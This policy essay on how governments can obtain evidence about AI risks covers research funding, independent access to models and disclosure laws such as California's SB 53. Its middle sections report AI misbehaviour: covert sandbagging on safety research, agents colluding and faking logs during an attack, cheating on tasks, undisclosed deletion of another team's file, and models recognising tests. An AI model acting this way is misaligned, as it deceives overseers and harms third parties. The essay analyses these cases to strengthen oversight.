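A company can influence the evidence by declining to publish a study or by never commissioning it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld damages against Ford after a jury had heard about its internal work on a dangerous fuel tank. Such cases give companies a reason to avoid documenting dangers.

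Researchers also prefer questions they can answer. It's fairly easy to count hostile statements about an ethnic group in a chatbot's output, and developers can train models not to make them. Subtler prejudice, such as the words and jobs a model associates with different groups, survives this training and is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a review that found that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, mostly measured a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report better safety scores just by making its models more capable.

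Research on unprecedented harms is also harder to fund, because reviewers usually want preliminary results and no one has them for a catastrophe that has never happened. Public and private funders are equally prone to this bias, and could reduce it by reserving part of their budgets for severe harms with little evidence and judging those projects on their methods. Casper and colleagues similarly worry that problems such as caste bias in India get less attention because most AI researchers work in a few rich countries.

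### When companies publish bad news

Company researchers reasonably reply that they often publish findings their employers would not want, such as the results of tests of whether models help novices with dangerous weapons. Much of what governments know about models' risky abilities comes from such tests, and a public laboratory with CAISI's budget could not have run them all.

This record can't show how much the companies leave out, because outsiders see only what a company chooses to release. Publishing some alarming results also advertises how powerful a product is. Publishing purely embarrassing results, such as a safeguard that failed because the company cut testing time, is a better test of candour.

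The researcher's right to publish protects a company-funded study. Doll published the asbestos study over the objections of Turner's directors. Public funding doesn't guarantee the right to publish, as CAISI's silence shows.

Private companies can also support public laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new biosecurity lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That could be twice the government's contribution, and the lab will have to study a danger that the two companies' products may increase. The gift is still worth accepting if the lab's scientists choose what to study and can publish their findings without the companies' consent.

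### When the researcher is an AI model

Developers increasingly use AI models to do research, but on 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The behaviour grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it. The company did not find the exact cause.

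The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble a person too, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of them. Refusing would also have harmed the research much less, since the people running the study would have known they had no result.

When an AI agent covertly underperforms on research, its developer gets a result that looks like evidence. If the agent gives up on a new monitoring method, the developer may conclude that the method doesn't work. If it makes only a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous ability in a model, the developer may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Both mistakes are most likely when a study finds nothing, and a regulator waiting for evidence would treat such a study as a reason to keep waiting.

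In the worked example, with a loss of 100 and a study that detects 90 percent of real dangers, waiting had an expected cost of 0.63, less than the rule's cost of 1. If agents doing the study fell short by the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra did, the study would detect only 56 percent of real dangers. Waiting would then cost about 2.3, and the regulators should act at once, but they would not know that their study had become less reliable. This is only an illustration, because coding scores don't translate directly into detection rates.

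OpenAI tested one family of tasks, and the gap was small enough that the model still did useful work. Safety research has far more questions than people to study them, so the finding is a reason to check AI's null results more carefully than its positive ones rather than to stop using AI. A laboratory can plant known flaws and count how many an agent finds, repeat a sample of the work with human researchers or another company's model, and run the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did. The last method could fail if a model learned to recognise that it was being tested.

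OpenAI also supported the companies' reply by publishing the study, since the result reflects badly on its own product. OpenAI had both the model and the records of its behaviour, and a public laboratory would need access to the model to repeat the work.

### What public money could settle first

Some disputed questions could be answered within months, especially those with a clear comparison and an outcome that arrives soon. Funders could pay independent teams to repeat OpenAI's matched tasks on other companies' models, which mainly takes computing and access. The teams could also check which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. A few grants the size of the Challenge Fund's would probably cover both projects.

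Trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work cost more, since they need volunteers, equipment and supervision, but they bear directly on marginal risk, the main point of dispute in 2024. Governments should pay for them regularly, because a result for one model may not hold for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's question of how criminals actually use AI would take longer to answer, as the evidence is scattered among police forces and companies. Researchers could not soon settle whether superintelligent AI would escape human control, whatever their budget. They can study only lesser behaviours that might lead to it, such as models evading their monitors.

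Someone also has to assess the research findings as a whole. The most developed attempt is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and modelled on the UN's climate panel. Ninety-six experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, including an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The writers had full control of the content and no industry affiliation.

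The International AI Safety Report reviews existing studies and presents no new experiments. Because AI research moves faster than peer review, it doesn't require its sources to be peer reviewed. It judges them by their originality, their influence and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. It sorts harms into malicious uses, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and states how strong the evidence is for each.

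The report's method depends more on judgment than the methods used in medicine. Health researchers have GRADE, a formal system for rating how much confidence a body of studies deserves, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Judging sources partly by influence may also favour subjects that already have money and attention. Funders can still use the report to find severe harms with weak evidence, such as loss of control, and pay for the missing studies.

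## Giving independent researchers access to the models

Researchers need access to models as well as funding. Anyone can download an open model, but the strongest models run on their developers' computers, so each developer decides who may examine them and how closely. If policymakers leave this decision to developers, they will mostly get the evidence developers are willing to provide.

### What each level of access can establish

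The weakest form is black-box access, in which a researcher sends prompts to a model and reads the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a model shows how it behaves in practice, which a company's documents can't do, and carries fewer risks than stronger access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explained why auditors need to do more than send prompts. An auditor limited to prompts may never try the one that triggers a failure, and can't tell whether a developer's fix removed a problem or hid it. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, and can train it further to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The paper also called for access to training data, documentation and the developer's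 own test results.

| Access | What a researcher can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a released model does something harmful, and how often | What it can do with its safeguards off |
| Interface without safeguards | Much of what the model is able to do | Whether it was holding back |
| Reasoning traces and logs | How it reached an answer, and what it did in real use | Processing that never appears in the text |
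| Weights and internal activations | Abilities that further training brings out, and signs that the model noticed a test | What its training rewarded |
| Training records | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | How staff supervise the model |
| Presence inside the company | Whether the developer's controls work in practice | Whatever the company declines to show |

A refusal hides what a model can do. When a public chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked on that prompt. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so a regulator needs to know what the model would answer without them.

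Developers usually show customers a summary of a model's reasoning or none of it, but government testers sometimes see all of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

Researchers working inside a company can find things that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of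 them joined the attack. Agents had also developed ways to fake records of their own actions, so it is risky to rely on logs alone.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they questioned the data, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. METR thought the additional data greatly strengthened the report, but the extra days depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

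### What Gray Swan found from outside

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish sooner. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

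OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so capable agents don't have to cheat often. No single developer's tests would have shown this, because each company tests its own products with its own methods. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass.

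Gray Swan's test can't explain the differences, because the explanation is in training records that outsiders don't have. GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat less because OpenAI trained it not to, or because it recognises tests more often. The test also doesn't cover unreleased models or other kinds of bad faith, such as GPT-6 Astra's covertly weak safety research.

Small samples also limit what testers can say about rare behaviour. If a model never cheats in 100 runs, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a tester needs roughly 30,000 runs with no cheating. Catastrophic behaviour might well be rarer than that, and developers have far more records of real use than any outsider could generate by testing.

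### Obstacles and the proposed safe harbor

A researcher has to try to break a safeguard to find out whether it holds, but many developers' terms of service forbid such attempts. A researcher who tries anyway may lose their account or be sued. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its product could reproduce frames from well-known films.

Developers also invite some groups to test models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but invited testers often get little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint about its access to o3 and o4-mini, two models released in 2025. METR still caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, and it warned that testing before release was not enough to manage risk. OpenAI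 denied compromising on safety. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic document showing that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. Anthropic released the model 12 days later.

In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to give independent testers a safe harbor. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith, followed rules of conduct and reported flaws responsibly. They would also stop banning those people's accounts, or let someone independent review the bans.

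The idea comes from computer security, where researchers had the same problem. Breaking into a system to find its flaws can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Many companies published promises not to sue researchers who reported flaws privately, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

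AI testing fits these protections badly. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give racist medical advice has found something important, but it isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not remove.

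The United States still has no federal safe harbor of this kind, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who blow the whistle but not outside testers. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith tests. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

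Companies can fairly object that criminals would pose as researchers. A safe harbor would deter most of them if it required people to register in advance or report to the company, and it would not excuse anyone who used a dangerous answer. Its main weakness is that it protects only tests that outsiders can already run, so it would not give them access to unreleased models or logs.

### State testers and subpoenas

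Governments can get more access to models than private researchers can, usually by asking for it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Developers let the institute test models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards off. But UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could offer it less access next time.

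In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but the administration was not releasing it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge the tests or learn from them.

American agencies can also compel companies to hand over records. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

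A subpoena can reach internal messages that no invited evaluator would see, and the company can't simply refuse. But it is a poor substitute for testing, because it brings in only what somebody wrote down, and the FTC normally keeps it confidential while it investigates. The agency is also asking whether the companies misled their customers, and a company could be honest with its customers about a dangerous model.

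### Evaluators inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
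|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls in training, tests and internal use | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
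| Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings | Training runs, through models' internal activations | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much more access than outsiders had before, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to people OpenAI has not approved in advance.

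The publication terms are harder to defend than the limits on access. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will reach people with some authority over the company, but not legislators.

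Apollo negotiated better terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

Money is a smaller problem in these pilots than in most outside testing. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation but used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and he cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

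Transluce has also promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Legislators should make that a condition of every such arrangement, because a list of refusals shows them where to compel access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Oxford policy institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are short by comparison, though Transluce expects to return in 2027 for a fuller assessment.

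### When a model recognises the test

Even with generous access, researchers may not get trustworthy results if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

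A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on it by reading the model's internal activations during its own audits. cheema (2026), writing under a pseudonym in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, and in 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

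The effect on a clean test result can be large. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model would do something dangerous in real use, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models that don't notice it. A safe model always passes. A clean result then lowers the regulator's estimate to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model notices the test and behaves itself with probability *a*, the estimate after a clean result is:

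0.2 × [1 − 0.9(1 − *a*)] / (0.2 × [1 − 0.9(1 − *a*)] + 0.8)

At *a* = 43 percent, the estimate falls only to about 11 percent. At 96 percent, it is still above 19 percent, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from the test. Neither published figure measures how often a model hides bad behaviour, so these are illustrations, and the second is close to a worst case. But Apollo had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model noticed tests so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

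A bad test result keeps more of its value as evidence than a good one, as an accident at the UK AI Security Institute showed. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to hack, with the model's cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software.

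Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

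Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training would be good news, but if the models had only become better at spotting tests, the improvement might disappear in real use.

Testers have a few ways to tell these explanations apart. They can make tests harder to recognise, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people really use a model. They can also suppress the internal activity associated with noticing tests. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders would need access to the model's activations to repeat that experiment. Records of real use avoid much of the problem, so Apollo's plan to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal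 use may be more informative than another round of tests.

Regulators can also demand a wider margin for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice requires companies to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests, and to include safety margins when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a version without safeguards could help a criminal as readily as a researcher. Competitors could use raw reasoning text to train imitations. The July accident showed that even careful outsiders can do damage. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating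 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Most of these worries concern how researchers get access, and secure designs can address them. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises don't take away a copy of the weights, and GovAI argues that embedding them can combine deeper access with stronger security. For researchers elsewhere, a developer can build an interface that runs approved experiments on a model's activations and returns only the results. Companies can also screen evaluators for security risks, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff.

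Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse a government access. Drug companies give the FDA their manufacturing methods, and the law forbids the agency to publish them. METR tried a private version of this arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning with METR, which wrote a confidential report for each company and a public report that included non-public information only with the companies' approval.

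A law could let the developer run the secure room while a regulator chooses the evaluators, rules on their requests for more access and decides on any edits to their conclusions. Security doesn't require the developer to make those decisions. The regulator would also receive the unredacted report. Congress could protect good-faith testing of released models even sooner. This testing would expose no weights, training records or unreleased products, so most of the developers' reasons for caution don't apply.

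## Requiring developers to disclose

Outside testers can examine only what a developer gives them access to. A disclosure rule requires the developer to write down what it knows about its own models and hand it over. The rule's drafters must decide which companies it covers, what those companies must reveal, to whom and when, who checks the disclosures, and what the penalty is for a false or missing document.

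California made these decisions in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, and gives public bodies ways to check. The state can therefore act before it knows which precautions work, which eases the evidence dilemma. Singer also helped write the California report, and one of his co-writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives companies' reports, so the Carnegie writers are not detached observers.

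The text of the law, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) page, creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they decide which abilities are dangerous, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new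 version and justify the change.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must say what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

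The law doesn't require an audit and relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but one that hardly uses them could comply by saying so. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes nothing, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. A developer can lower its risk of breaking its framework by promising little in it.

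### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, to which Illinois added an independent audit that no other American jurisdiction required at the time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares them with the EU's voluntary code of practice.

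| Regime | Developers covered | What they disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Framework and model reports to the public, internal-use risks to the state | The Attorney General can sue, but no audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | Framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the state | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
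| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety framework and incidents | An independent auditor |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |

The American laws favour public documents, while the EU has companies disclose more to its regulator and less to the public. A company writing for the public will leave out whatever might help a criminal or a competitor, but a regulator reading alone may miss an error that outside researchers would have spotted. There would be little downside to amending SB 53 so that companies also send the Office of Emergency Services the unredacted versions they already have to keep.

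The laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion.

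### Employees as a check

Nobody inspects the companies under SB 53, so enforcement depends partly on staff reporting false claims. Frontier developers may not punish a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

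The weakness in SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes an engineer on a product team who finds an alarming test result and, on a plain reading, contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. It offers much less to someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule, which is more likely when the rules mostly concern paperwork.

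### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' fifteen objectives are a useful checklist for these laws, because none depends on a view about which AI risk is worst. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States had one objective fully in place, a government testing institute, while the EU had nine fully in place and five more in part. State laws have since changed the situation in the United States.

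| Group | Objective | Where it is now law, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Government AI institute | No statute in the US or UK, though both have one; the EU has its AI Office |
| Records about the model | Registration with the government | EU, China |
| | Basic facts and intended uses | California, New York, EU |
| Records about risk | Internal risk assessment | California, New York, EU |
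| | Independent assessment | Illinois, EU |
| | Plan to reduce risks | California, New York, Illinois, EU |
| | Monitoring reports after release | EU |
| Records about operations | Security measures | California, New York, EU |
| | Computing power used | EU |
| | Shutdown procedures | EU |
| Outside scrutiny | Public and full versions of documents | California, New York, EU |
| | Courts compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None of these |
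| Warnings | Labels on AI-generated content | California, China, EU |
| | Whistleblower protection | California, China, EU |
| | Incident reporting | California, New York, Illinois, EU |

The words "in part" are an important qualification in several rows. For example, an Illinois auditor examines a company's safety practices, which is not the same as testing its model. California has also begun to build a market for outside checks. Two laws signed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, made it the third state with a recognised system of independent AI verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

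The most surprising gap in California's SB 53 is that it defines frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them but doesn't require developers to publish that number. Each developer determines for itself whether a model crosses the threshold, and outsiders can only estimate.

### Which models the threshold reaches

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that those public estimates of the computing used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

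SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure includes them too. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under Californian law.

Anthropic is probably still covered. "Most" implies that some models used more, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that these include the Mythos and Fable models, while several versions of Opus fall below the line. One model above 10²⁶ makes a company a frontier developer, but most of its duties then apply only to its frontier models. It must publish a report when it releases one, send the state its assessment of their internal use, and write a framework that applies to them. SB 53 requires none of this for a smaller model that performs just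 as well, though Anthropic voluntarily publishes safety documents for its smaller models.

A developer has no duties under the law if all its models are trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable those models are. While the state bills were still pending, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that compute thresholds can miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training.

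The whistleblower chapter avoids the problem because its definition of catastrophic risk covers any "foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model, with no computing threshold. A risk assessor at Anthropic can therefore report a danger from a small Claude model even though the company has no duty to assess or disclose it.

Casper and colleagues defended computing thresholds by arguing that a badly placed one does little harm in a process rule, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is true of a threshold set too low. But if a threshold is set too high, or technical progress makes it outdated, the developer of a dangerous model may not have to do the paperwork.

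### What could replace it

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are good criteria for comparing the alternatives.

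Lowering the threshold is the simplest repair. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 will exceed 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ would roughly double the number of models covered. If the forecast relied on the same inflated estimates that Kaplan corrected, the true counts would be smaller. The repair also wouldn't last. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of these gains.

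A relative threshold covers every model within, for example, a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which avoids the problem of a fixed threshold covering more and more ordinary models. But it doesn't address efficient models, because each larger training run raises the threshold, and another capable model trained with little compute may fall below it.

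Researchers could instead measure what a model has learned. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, with lower loss meaning better prediction. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A developer could make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. Outsiders also can't check the figure without access to the model and an agreed set of text.

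Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but developers get the results only after training, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Tests therefore work better as a supplement to a compute threshold. They are used this way in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its reach, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

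The remaining option is to cover companies rather than models. A company knows its revenue and research spending before it trains anything, and auditors can check both. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that each company log all its computing by purpose and publish the totals. They acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that a company publish how it divides its computing, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

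A company-based rule could miss a small firm with a dangerous model, so a legislature should also keep a test based on the model's computing power or ability. For large firms, California could attach disclosure duties to every foundation model they release or use extensively, as it already does for whistleblowers. To limit paperwork, it could let one report cover a family of models and exempt any model clearly weaker than one the company has already reported on.

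### Whether the documents are informative

A disclosure rule can cover the right companies and still produce documents with little substance. The evidence so far comes mostly from frameworks that companies wrote voluntarily. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation, so they set a high standard for a young field, but a company could have scored 52 percent by copying its rivals' best practices.

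Compliance is harder to judge because companies choose their own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not required in this case. Even if the accusation was wrong, the framework was too vague for an informed reader to tell.

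A detailed document can be valuable even when its conclusion is weak. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research because it could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review, found that the company based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests were already too easy for the model. METR could weigh this evidence only because it knew about the survey. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results, but a summary could have reported the conclusion without mentioning the survey. The rule should also require the method, the sample size and the reasons a developer might be wrong.

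### Objections and replies

Opponents say disclosure laws create paperwork without improving safety. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, objects to "complex, costly administrative processes" whose costs fall far beyond the state that imposes them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy. AEI, which is also sceptical of regulation, disagrees, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

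The burden on the companies concerned is probably small. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies what major developers already claim to do. But this also weakens the case for the law's benefits, because a rule that changes little reveals little. The law is useful mainly because it stops companies from abandoning their practices when they become inconvenient and makes false claims punishable. Disclosure also depends on someone reading the documents, and legislatures have a long history of ordering reports that nobody files or uses.

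Casper and colleagues think documents change behaviour even if few people read them. They call this the "7D effect", a duty of due diligence that comes from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds. "Discoverable" means an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see the document. Once the law requires a company to record a danger, its managers know a court may later compare the warning with what they did, so ignoring the danger becomes more expensive than fixing it.

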